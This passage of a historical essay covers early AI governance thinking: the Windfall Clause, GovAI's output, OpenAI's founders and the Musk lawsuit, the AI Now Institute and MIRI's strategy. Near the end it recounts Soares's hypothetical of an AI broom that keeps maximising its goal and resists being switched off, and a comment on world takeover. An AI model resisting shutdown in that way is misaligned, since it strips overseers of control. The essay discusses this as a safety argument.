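*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a fuller report, gave more attention to market structure. It suggested that AI might be a natural global oligopoly, an industry that tends towards a few dominant companies unless someone intervenes. A system that learns one task may be able to use what it has learned in another, which favours companies with data on many subjects. But the report added that if skills don't transfer well, each industry might have its own monopoly, and that better algorithms or privacy laws could make large stores of data less valuable.

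O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that having governments tax the profits might be better overall. But they argued that the clause could send money to people in other countries, and that it requires persuading a few companies rather than a political majority. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle-ground approach to the same problem, in case taxes prove insufficient. The shorter paper adds that sharing the windfall would make popular pressure for "drastic responses" less likely. A critic of corporate power would see that as a reason against the clause, because public pressure is one of the few things that can force a powerful company to change.

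The clause also does little to limit a company's power. A company whose profits reached 20 per cent of gross world product would give away about a third of them, leaving it with profits equal to 13 per cent of gross world product and full control of its AI. The best argument that the clause would restrain anyone is that companies have less reason to cut safety to win a race if they know the losers will share in the winner's profits. This amounts to lowering the enmity in the 2013 model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) develops this argument.

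This is good evidence for the weak version of the political-composition explanation. The group studied corporate wealth seriously, and its first detailed remedy was a voluntary contract. Libertarianism is not the only possible source of that choice, because effective altruists tend to favor philanthropy and the group supported public solutions as well. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, which is another reason not to attribute the choice to ideology alone.

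### A count of topics

The table shows the rough length in pages of each section of the agenda, leaving out the introduction and the appendix. I used the contents page to count from the start of each section to the start of the next.

| Subject | Pages | Share of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and mapping AI progress | 10 | 27% |
| Misalignment and technical safety | 9 | 24% |
| Races and how to avoid them | 5 | 14% |
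| Companies, inequality, public opinion and economic rivalry | 4 | 11% |
| Ideal governance | 4 | 11% |
| Forms of government, including surveillance and repression | 3 | 8% |
| Other international security | 2 | 5% |

Races, companies and forms of government together take up 12 pages, about a third of the total. In *Superintelligence*, the two most relevant chapters make up about 15 per cent of the book. The safety pages contain unusually long footnotes, so the comparison probably overstates the space given to misalignment.

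GovAI's annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 describe each publication. The next table includes the group's own reports, papers, manuscripts and theses about AI or existential risk. It leaves out opinion pieces, talks, reading lists and the separate lists of affiliates' work. Each work counts once, in the year it first appeared on a list, under its main subject.

| Main subject | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
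|---|---|---|---|---|
| General governance, norms and standards | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Rivalry and war between states | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Who controls AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Forecasts and public opinion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 7 | 26 |

Another reader might classify two or three of these papers differently. For instance, a 2019 paper on what happens if AI needs less data covers market concentration among other effects, and counting it under companies would raise that total to five. The zero for misalignment is harder to interpret, because Dafoe regarded technical safety as a neighbouring field with its own researchers. Even so, the complaint that AI safety looked only at disobedient machines does not fit this group.

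Work on companies grew from nothing in 2018 to three of the seven new items in 2020. Those three were a paper on corporate patents and other intellectual property, one on how national security might affect antitrust decisions, and a report on how outsiders could check developers' claims. Leung, O'Keefe or Miles Brundage led or co-wrote all four works on companies, and Dafoe had thanked all three of them in the 2018 agenda. So the growth came mostly from people already around the group, not from later recruits with other politics. By 2020 O'Keefe and Brundage were both working at OpenAI, so employees of an AI company had led three of the four works.

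## OpenAI: company founders who feared a single controller of AI

OpenAI, where O'Keefe and Brundage were working by 2020, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, ran the engineering. They were the kind of technologists Chiang wrote about, and none of them was a social scientist. Yet they worried from the start that one company or person would control AI.

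All four count as insiders. Musk had paid for the 2015 safety grants, and Altman had blogged about the dangers of machine intelligence that spring. Brockman and Sutskever qualify by only a few weeks, because they were drafting the launch announcement in November 2015.

### The launch statement and its backers

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. The collection is incomplete because each side released what helped its case, but the founders wrote the emails privately to each other.

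Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraph. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Neither phrase is in the statement that OpenAI (2015) published. Brockman and Sutskever wrote there that AI should extend each person's own will and be spread as widely and evenly as possible "in the spirit of liberty", but they did not mention the concern about concentration that spreading it was meant to address.

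The original wording also included the qualification "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduced it with the phrase "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site has the same date but leaves out "safely". Someone may just have tidied up an awkward phrase, but the word was the sentence's only hint that spreading AI widely could itself be dangerous.

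The statement listed Peter Thiel among the donors, along with Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator and three organisations. Together they had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever the others didn't give. The donors gave far less than they had committed. OpenAI said the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, Fortune (2024) reported.

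Neither figure shows whether Thiel paid anything. The collected emails mention him once, when Altman refers to him as a part-time partner at Y Combinator. He was not on the five-person governing board that Altman proposed in June 2015, which consisted of Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Thiel was a named backer, but there is no sign that he influenced OpenAI's aims. Still, Thiel, an open libertarian, and Hoffman, who supported the other side in the 2016 presidential election, both publicly backed a project that aimed to keep AI from being controlled by a few people.

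### Who feared whom

In May 2015 Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its leaders had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The early writers on AI risk had mostly pictured a race between states and overlooked companies, but Altman and Musk were thinking of Google and its subsidiary DeepMind.

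| Date | Who was worried | About whom | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2015 | Altman | Google | A nonprofit that owns the technology, with five people deciding the hard cases |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Paying whatever it took to hire the best researchers |
| July 2017 | Musk and Brockman | China | A for-profit company from 2018, and a government project at some later date |
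| August–September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind | A binding agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI |
| January–February 2018 | Musk | Google | Attaching OpenAI to Tesla |

The 2017 quarrel started over money. Sutskever had concluded that progress depended on the size of experiments, and that OpenAI needed to go from 600 specialised processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. Donations seemed unlikely to cover the costs for long, so the four discussed a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it.

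On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, giving him four of the seven votes at the start. He wrote that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members and perhaps to 16, when his four seats would be a quarter of the total. But every new director would need the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's appointees could have rejected every candidate and kept his majority indefinitely.

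A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though he said he didn't want it. They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

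They also challenged Altman, saying they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive and asking how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. The for-profit plan stalled. He left the board in February 2018, after arguing that only Tesla's money could make OpenAI a counterweight to Google.

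### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission and profiting from it. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* reports Altman's testimony that Musk at first wanted 90 per cent of the equity and later wanted less, but always a majority. Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, also reported Sutskever's testimony that Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive.

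Altman had a lot to lose, and he was recalling conversations from nearly nine years earlier. The emails support part of his account, since Brockman wrote in a September 2017 text message that Musk was fairly firm about holding between 50 and 60 per cent. They contain nothing about the 90 per cent or the children. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's private diary from November 2017 to argue that the others had secret plans of their own.

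On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that his lawyers planned to appeal. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose.

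A remark Altman made on a podcast may be the most telling evidence on the question of a single controller. OpenAI's directors fired him in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of them were leaving. California Insider quotes him as saying that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had wanted a guarantee that nobody could keep absolute control, and by 2023 a formal guarantee existed, but it failed the first time anyone used it.

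### Bostrom's case against openness

People can agree that concentrated power is the problem but disagree about the remedy. The founders' first remedy was to publish their research and get AI into as many hands as possible. Brockman explained to *Wired* in March 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

Others who worried about AI objected at once. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a Slate Star Codex essay by Scott Alexander and warned him that openness might make the world less safe. Sutskever agreed with much of this. He replied that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits, not necessarily the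 science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

Bostrom gave the fullest version of the objection in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he finished in 2016 and published in 2017. He distinguished between openness about a developer's source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected most openness to do good in the short run, because more people can use an idea once it is public. He also thought sharing safety techniques and goals would probably help in the long run.

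Publishing code and science was different because it helps trailing teams catch up. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but one with a month's lead will lose if it runs the same tests. Openness could therefore make it impossible to win while using any safety method that takes time or limits what the system can do.

In the earlier example from the 2013 race model, with two teams and full enmity, a leader that publishes enough to cut its lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 0.7 to 0.9. In most cases, openness about capabilities also raises the risk in the model.

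Bostrom took the founders' fear seriously and accepted that openness might make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But openness can also tighten the race to develop AI, which raises the risk of misalignment. Whether someone accepts that trade-off depends on whether they think a dictator or misalignment is more likely, and a libertarian and a socialist could agree about that.

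OpenAI's own leaders soon found another weakness in the remedy. By mid-2017 Sutskever believed that only laboratories with very large computers could compete. If so, publishing research would do little for people who couldn't afford such computers. One of his goals was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", although the group wanted power spread evenly. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, added in January 2018 that open research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale.

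### The policy team and the Charter

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, joined OpenAI in 2016 and built up its policy work. He counts as a newcomer under the 2016 cut-off, and his politics at the time are not well documented. Clark co-wrote the report on malicious use, and Brundage moved to his team from Bostrom's Oxford institute in 2018, so the team's concerns overlapped heavily with the institute's. Brockman had heard that governments mistrusted recommendations from companies, and he wanted OpenAI to give them "trusted, unbiased policy advice". By March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 people, and policy was one of its three main areas of work, alongside capabilities and safety.

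That February OpenAI had announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version for about nine months because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. OpenAI still wanted to prevent concentrated power, but it had given up its original plan of doing so by releasing its work openly.

OpenAI had already said in its Charter of April 2018, a short statement of principles still on its site in June 2026, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. It also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all. It did not define "unduly" or name an outsider who would judge what counted as undue.

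The other important clause addresses OpenAI's fear of a race late in AGI's development that would leave no time for precautions. If another project that shared humanity's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Case-by-case agreements would settle the details, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

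In the race model, this clause amounts to a promise to feel no enmity towards a careful rival. If both teams kept such a promise, neither would gain by neglecting safety. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, when it had the most to lose by saying yes. The clause is also in tension with the one on power, because merging the two leading projects would leave fewer people in control of the result.

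The Charter names no drafters. OpenAI said it reflected strategy refined over two years, with comments from many people inside and outside the organization. Altman sent Musk a draft containing both clauses on 2 April, six weeks after Musk had left the board, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. Whoever wrote the clauses, company founders approved them four months before the Oxford agenda was published.

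### The commitments by late 2026

In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the capped company with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still formally controls. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritize safety. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, concluded that the Charter had survived, including the promise to stop and assist, but that the nonprofit was no longer guaranteed to govern AGI once it exists.

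The nonprofit's formal control of the company may not mean much. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment from October 2026, reports that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who joined that September. It also points to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and Brockman own shares. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla because Tesla's duty was to its shareholders. OpenAI's Charter also commits it to minimising conflicts of interest.

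The language about power has become stronger. Altman's first principle in *Our principles* (2026) was to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", almost the same wording as in his 2015 draft. OpenAI wrote in another 2026 post that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. The new principles do not include a promise to stop competing. Altman expected only periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He also now considered the worry about GPT-2 misplaced.

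In November 2026 Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This is a reasonable view and a familiar one in antitrust law, but the Charter had treated competition in the late stages of AGI development as a danger, and OpenAI was by then one of the leading competitors. The Decoder noticed a related gap in the April principles. Altman promised everybody access to AI but not a choice among many providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre and still call the result decentralised.

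### Fear and self-interest

The founders' stated fear of concentrated power could be sincere and still be useful to them. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that the best way to become a leading research institution was to shift the conversation towards humanity winning and away from any one company. In 2018 he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Each founder also feared power in the hands of someone who stood in his way. Musk wanted to beat DeepMind, and the others wanted a company that Musk did not run.

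OpenAI's founders were just as quick to see self-interest in others. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice, and later gave half of the board seats to people from outside the companies. The Partnership was the industry's own response to questions about its conduct, and it had no enforcement power. When people protested against Google's military work in 2018, they were Google's employees, not the Partnership. Brockman believed Hassabis had created the Partnership to draw attention away from OpenAI. He still suggested its head for OpenAI's board, because she would bring "outside credibility".

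Self-interest can't fully explain this fear, though. Brockman and Sutskever risked losing Musk, their most important donor, when they sent the September 2017 email, and they did lose him. Musk's complaints about DeepMind were as strong in private as in public. The founders would probably not have used the fear against each other in private if it had been only a slogan.

The strong version of the political-composition explanation does not easily explain this. Rich technologists who wrote about liberty and individual wills, and whose named backers included a libertarian, brought concern about a company's power into the field before most of the newcomers arrived. Chiang also feared Google, but he wanted the industry regulated, while Musk and Altman set up a competitor.

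The founders' politics explain that difference in remedies poorly, even though it looks like support for the weak version. In his first email Altman promised to comply with and "aggressively support all regulation", and he and Musk planned a public letter on the subject. Brockman expected the work to end up as a government project. Most of their concrete plans gave the person proposing them a share of control. Altman included himself among his five proposed trustees, and Musk's safeguard against Google was a laboratory under his own control.

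## The AI Now Institute: critics of corporate power from outside the field

Kate Crawford worked for Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker for Google when they founded the AI Now Institute to study AI's effects on people with less power than those companies. They fit the political-composition explanation better than any other newcomers of these years. They came from outside transhumanism and effective altruism, and Crawford argued that fear of superintelligent machines was distracting people from harm that was already happening.

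The institute began as a one-day symposium on AI's effects over the next five to ten years, which Crawford and Whittaker chaired at New York University on 7 July 2016 and organised with the Obama White House. The AI Now Institute recalls that 100 experts first spent the day in a closed workshop. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) quotes Crawford asking who would benefit, who would face the risks and "who gets to decide how these systems work". Companies also took part. GeekWire reported that DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described the strict British rules on patient data, and that another speaker replied drily that in the United States "you just get the data", so he could move faster there.

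The AI Now Institute opened on 15 November 2017. Neither founder named a party or an ideology in the university's announcement, NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, but their allies give some indication of their politics. They partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union, and their advisory board included the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and a former Obama official. The institute's publications are more direct. In *AI Now 2017 Report*, published that autumn, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) expressed a concern that an Extropian would not have shared, warning that managing workers by algorithm might replace bargaining, "increasing owner power under the guise of technical neutrality".

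### Who worries about superintelligence

Crawford had criticized the founders' priorities in June 2016, in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Musk, Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars, but that this "hand-wringing is a distraction" from the racism and sexism that people were already building into machine learning. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, she suggested that they worried because the loudest voices belonged to "affluent white men", for whom perhaps the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She argued that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate threats. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) repeated the charge of distraction in Nature, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*.

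This explanation attributes the worry to social position rather than ideology. It implies that a wealthy white socialist would have the same blind spot and that a poor libertarian might not. It is related to the political-composition explanation, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Crawford's most serious example in the New York Times (2016) was software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. It was also twice as likely to wrongly mark white defendants as low risk. Nobody outside the company that made the software could tell why, because the company kept its formulas secret.

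Part of the reason may have been arithmetic. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. The software marks 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second as high risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those marked and 20 per cent of the rest would reoffend, so a mark implies the same risk in either group. But the software wrongly marks 20 of the 60 people in the first group who would not reoffend (33 per cent), and only 10 of the 70 in the second (14 per cent). When groups reoffend at different rates, software generally can't be fair in both senses, and somebody has to choose between them. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) warned in *AI Now Report 2018* against treating such political questions as technical ones.

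The ProPublica case is good evidence that AI was harming people in 2016, but it does not explain why Musk and Bostrom worried about something else. Plenty of affluent white men did not share their fear. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, the Google co-founder, with a fortune of about $120 billion, dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Wealth, race and sex can hardly explain a disagreement among people who share all three. They might better explain why so few people in that circle, on either side, worried about courtroom software.

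Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had used a survey of experts to argue against Bostrom. Allan Dafoe, soon to lead the Oxford group, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered him in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that *Superintelligence* owed its influence to its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. This could also serve as a reply to Crawford, who had not addressed the explanation either, because if the explanation is sound, its appeal to affluent men doesn't matter.

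Another reply is that the two concerns are compatible. Many of the people worried about extinction made this point in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, which appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin. But the two concerns can still compete for the same money. *Mind the Gap!* calls this the distraction argument, which holds that talent, funding and attention are finite and that people whom AI harms today have to wait.

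Funding figures from the time don't suggest that work on present harms was short of money. By 2017 donors had raised $26 million for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint Harvard and MIT project that Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) evaluated. Its stated purpose was to protect fairness, human autonomy and justice. The $26 million was nearly four times the $7 million in safety grants that the Future of Life Institute announced in 2015, although this comparison leaves out OpenAI and the Leverhulme Trust's gift to Cambridge. No one can say, either, how much funding research on discrimination would have received if Musk and Bostrom had kept quiet.

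### The early reports and the Google protests

The first AI Now report, from 2016, was a 25-page paper for the White House. According to Boing Boing (2016), people at the workshop remarked that the means of building AI were expensive and "limited to a handful of large actors". Sutskever reached much the same conclusion at OpenAI about a year later. The report's remedies were modest. It proposed involving marginalised people in overseeing AI and clarifying that American laws on computer fraud and copyright do not forbid independent audits.

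In 2017 Campolo and colleagues made ten recommendations. The first was that public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders can't examine. They also wanted companies to test systems for bias before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. They thought the debate about robots taking jobs had missed the more immediate issue that employers were already using AI to hire, watch and dismiss people, often without their knowledge. None of the ten recommendations explicitly asked for a new law to restrain companies.

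In March 2018 news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone surveillance programme. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes what followed. About 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment and misconduct, which helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. Whittaker, still at Google, took part in the Maven campaign and helped organise the walkout.

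Belfield attributes such successes largely to the scarcity of AI specialists. Companies could not easily replace them, and even those with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Companies that sell to the public also fear bad publicity. Temporary workers who label images lack the specialists' bargaining power. Employees also had to start protesting again with each new project. When they discovered that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, two of them called their position "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

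Belfield was working at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded, when he treated strikes and boycotts as a serious way to influence AI and cited AI Now's reports in his discussion of them.

The institute's demands became much firmer after the protests. In December 2018 Whittaker and colleagues asked governments to give existing agencies, such as those for health or education, more power to oversee AI in their own areas. They argued that a national AI safety body would lack the expertise to do this. They called for strict national laws on facial recognition that would give communities the right to refuse it. They also wanted companies to put ordinary employees on their boards, give up trade secrecy when selling to the state, and protect staff who organise or refuse work for reasons of conscience.

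AI Now's researchers no longer trusted ethical codes. Google had published its principles without naming anyone to oversee them, and in one experiment, telling engineers to consider a professional code of ethics made no observable difference to their decisions. The researchers also thought this kind of "trust us" governance might delay regulation.

Some of the cases behind these demands concern governments' use of algorithms. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of home care a week based on a nurse's assessment. In 2016 the state began using a proprietary algorithm to set hours instead, and cut hers without explanation. The US immigration agency changed its risk software so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody. That software did exactly what the agency wanted, so neither misalignment nor a biased dataset was to blame.

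Their account of a third case contains an error. The ACLU had used Amazon's facial recognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the system wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues gave an error rate of nearly 40 per cent for non-white members and 5 per cent for white ones. But Congress had roughly 100 non-white members, so a rate of 40 per cent would mean about 40 errors, more than the total of 28. Nearly 40 per cent of the 28 members wrongly matched were people of colour. The true error rates were therefore nearer 10 and 4 per cent, which is still a serious difference.

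### Two lists of problems

| Problem | Oxford's agenda, 2018 | AI Now, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Company power | A few companies might capture most of the value of AI | Very few companies can build AI at scale, and secrecy laws protect them from scrutiny |
| Surveillance | Could make a dictatorship permanent | Police use in American cities; mass detention in Xinjiang |
| Work | Job losses and retraining | Monitoring, hiring, dismissal and bargaining power |
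| Discrimination | An example of a fault that a company patched | A main subject throughout |
| Misalignment | About a quarter of the pages | In none of the 20 recommendations of 2017 and 2018 |
| Races between states | About a seventh of the pages | In none of the 20 recommendations |

Despite their quarrel, the two groups shared concerns about surveillance and corporate power. Dafoe wrote about how extreme both could become, while AI Now described companies and governments that people could already sue. Politics may explain this difference, but so might the groups' disciplines, time horizons or funding.

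Time horizon alone predicts much of the table. The 2016 symposium explicitly covered the near term, and anyone who looks only ten years ahead has reason to study court software before superintelligence. But politics can influence the choice of horizon. Crawford focused on the near term on the grounds that people with little power were already being harmed, which is partly a political judgement.

Researchers' training does not fully explain which institute they joined. Miles Brundage had studied the social side of science and technology, which would have suited AI Now, but he joined Bostrom's institute. Legal work may be a better example of how AI Now's concerns could appeal to libertarians and trade unionists alike. The Electronic Frontier Foundation received $235,000 from the Harvard and MIT initiative to challenge secret software in criminal trials, one of AI Now's main concerns.

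The same initiative funded both sides of the comparison, so funding does not clearly distinguish them either. AI Now received $662,000, Oxford's GovAI $250,000 and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre $252,291, according to Etulain and colleagues. Reid Hoffman, who had also backed OpenAI, and Luminate, a foundation set up by Pierre Omidyar's group, each put $10 million into the initiative. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, also lists past support from Microsoft Research and DeepMind. If company money discouraged criticism, it had little visible effect on AI Now. Despite the shared funder, the Oxford group relied much more than AI Now on money from people close to effective altruism.

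AI Now and the Oxford group differed in politics, training, time horizon and, in part, funding, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences mattered. Finding out would require a left-wing group with a long time horizon, or a libertarian one that studied employers.

The remedies are better evidence for the weak version of the explanation. The Oxford group offered companies the voluntary Windfall Clause, while AI Now wanted regulators, lawsuits and worker representation. Whittaker and colleagues also asked for more money for labour organising, which the method of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn would probably have ruled out. Yet AI Now's demands hardened in little more than a year, when its founders' politics had probably changed much less than their experience of Google. And none of the 20 recommendations proposed breaking up a company.

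### From New York University to 2026

Whittaker left Google in 2019. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, appointed her, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West as advisers. Whittaker thus went to advise a regulator of technology companies in the same year that Dafoe joined one, DeepMind.

The institute says it became independent of the university in 2022 and no longer accepts corporate donations. Kak and West now run it, with Whittaker as chief adviser. InfluenceWatch notes that Crawford was no longer active there by June 2024. Its supporters are still mostly large foundations, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the institute's policy research.

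By 2023 the AI Now Institute had made competition law one of its main remedies, though it was missing from the institute's early recommendations. In its report that year, the institute also proposed requiring technology companies to show that their AI products do no harm. In September 2025 it commented on the court's remedy in the US government's monopoly case against Google.

In *Artificial Power*, the institute's June 2025 report, Kate Brennan, Kak and West argued that companies were using the promise of AGI to justify their growing power and put off questions about present harm. Crawford had aimed the charge of distraction at people who feared superintelligence in 2016, but by 2025 its main target was the companies trying to build it. The report urged campaigners to organise with workers and connect AI to issues people already cared about. According to the AI Now Institute, West made a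 similar appeal that summer in response to President Trump's AI plan, saying that "the public should have a voice" in whether and how companies use the technology.

The institute has since moved closer to the subjects AI safety researchers study. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, specializes in safety-critical systems, and it has an adviser on safety and security. In November 2026 it published a guest report by Maroussia Lévesque on how AI companies' corporate structures keep them accountable to their missions. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had left that question unsettled six months earlier.

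## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept to technical research while Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI took up governance. It turned to policy only in 2024, under much the same leadership. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's ideas for years and then became an important funder of governance research. Both organizations were in the field before 2016, so their histories are fairly direct evidence of whether insiders changed what they worked on, and why.

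In 2013 MIRI cut back on public outreach to concentrate on mathematics, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director at the time, and Nate Soares succeeded him in June 2015. In August 2016 MIRI (2016) listed its priorities in order as progress on its technical problems, a larger team, and closer ties with other researchers, and the list did not include policy.

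MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that senior staff now expected AGI sooner, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without a major conceptual advance. AlphaGo's success had also persuaded Allan Dafoe to turn to governance, but it led MIRI to do more technical work. If AGI was close, few important newcomers would have time to enter the field, so MIRI wanted better relations with OpenAI, DeepMind and the others already in it. It also gave more weight to systems resembling existing ones, and kept some research secret in case it helped somebody build AGI faster. Soares handed administrative duties to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, to have more time for research.

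Dafoe and Soares did different work, which explains well enough why they responded so differently to the same event, though politics could in principle explain it too. Dafoe was a political scientist, and MIRI had spent four years building a team to do mathematics. MIRI also had good reason to specialise because it was small, with a planned budget of about $2.25 million for 2017.

### Why MIRI put control of the machine first

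In *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Soares (2017) used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that picks the action with the highest expected score, and a full cauldron scores 1. Once the cauldron looks full, the broom might be 99.9 per cent sure of success. Because there could be a leak, another bucket would raise that probability slightly, so the broom keeps fetching water. Being switched off would lower the expected score, so a sufficiently capable broom would also try to stop Mickey from switching it off.

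Soares argued that until someone knows how to give a general AI a limited goal, a well-meaning developer and a cruel one will get equally bad results. He called it important to ask what bad actors might do with advanced AI and how it would affect the distribution of wealth, but he thought these questions would matter only if people could first make general AI reasonably safe and reliable.

A socialist could accept this reasoning, but it depends on the assumptions that misalignment is the default and that AI has to be very advanced before anyone can use it to gain dangerous power. The second assumption is doubtful, because the American immigration agency's detention software, one of AI Now's examples, was far from general intelligence.

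MIRI's staff did think about how AI might change the balance of power. Their December 2017 fundraising appeal included a section on strategic background (MIRI 2017). Some readers mistook its eight numbered steps for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that the steps were what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI itself.

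In the comments on Soares's talk, a reader worried that people might use AI to attempt a world takeover. A commenter from MIRI replied that the institute's staff tended to favour finding the least ambitious system that could end the period of acute danger. The commenter said the system shouldn't take over the world if any more modest approach would work, because every added capability makes an accident more likely. Someone mainly concerned with power would have objected to the takeover itself.

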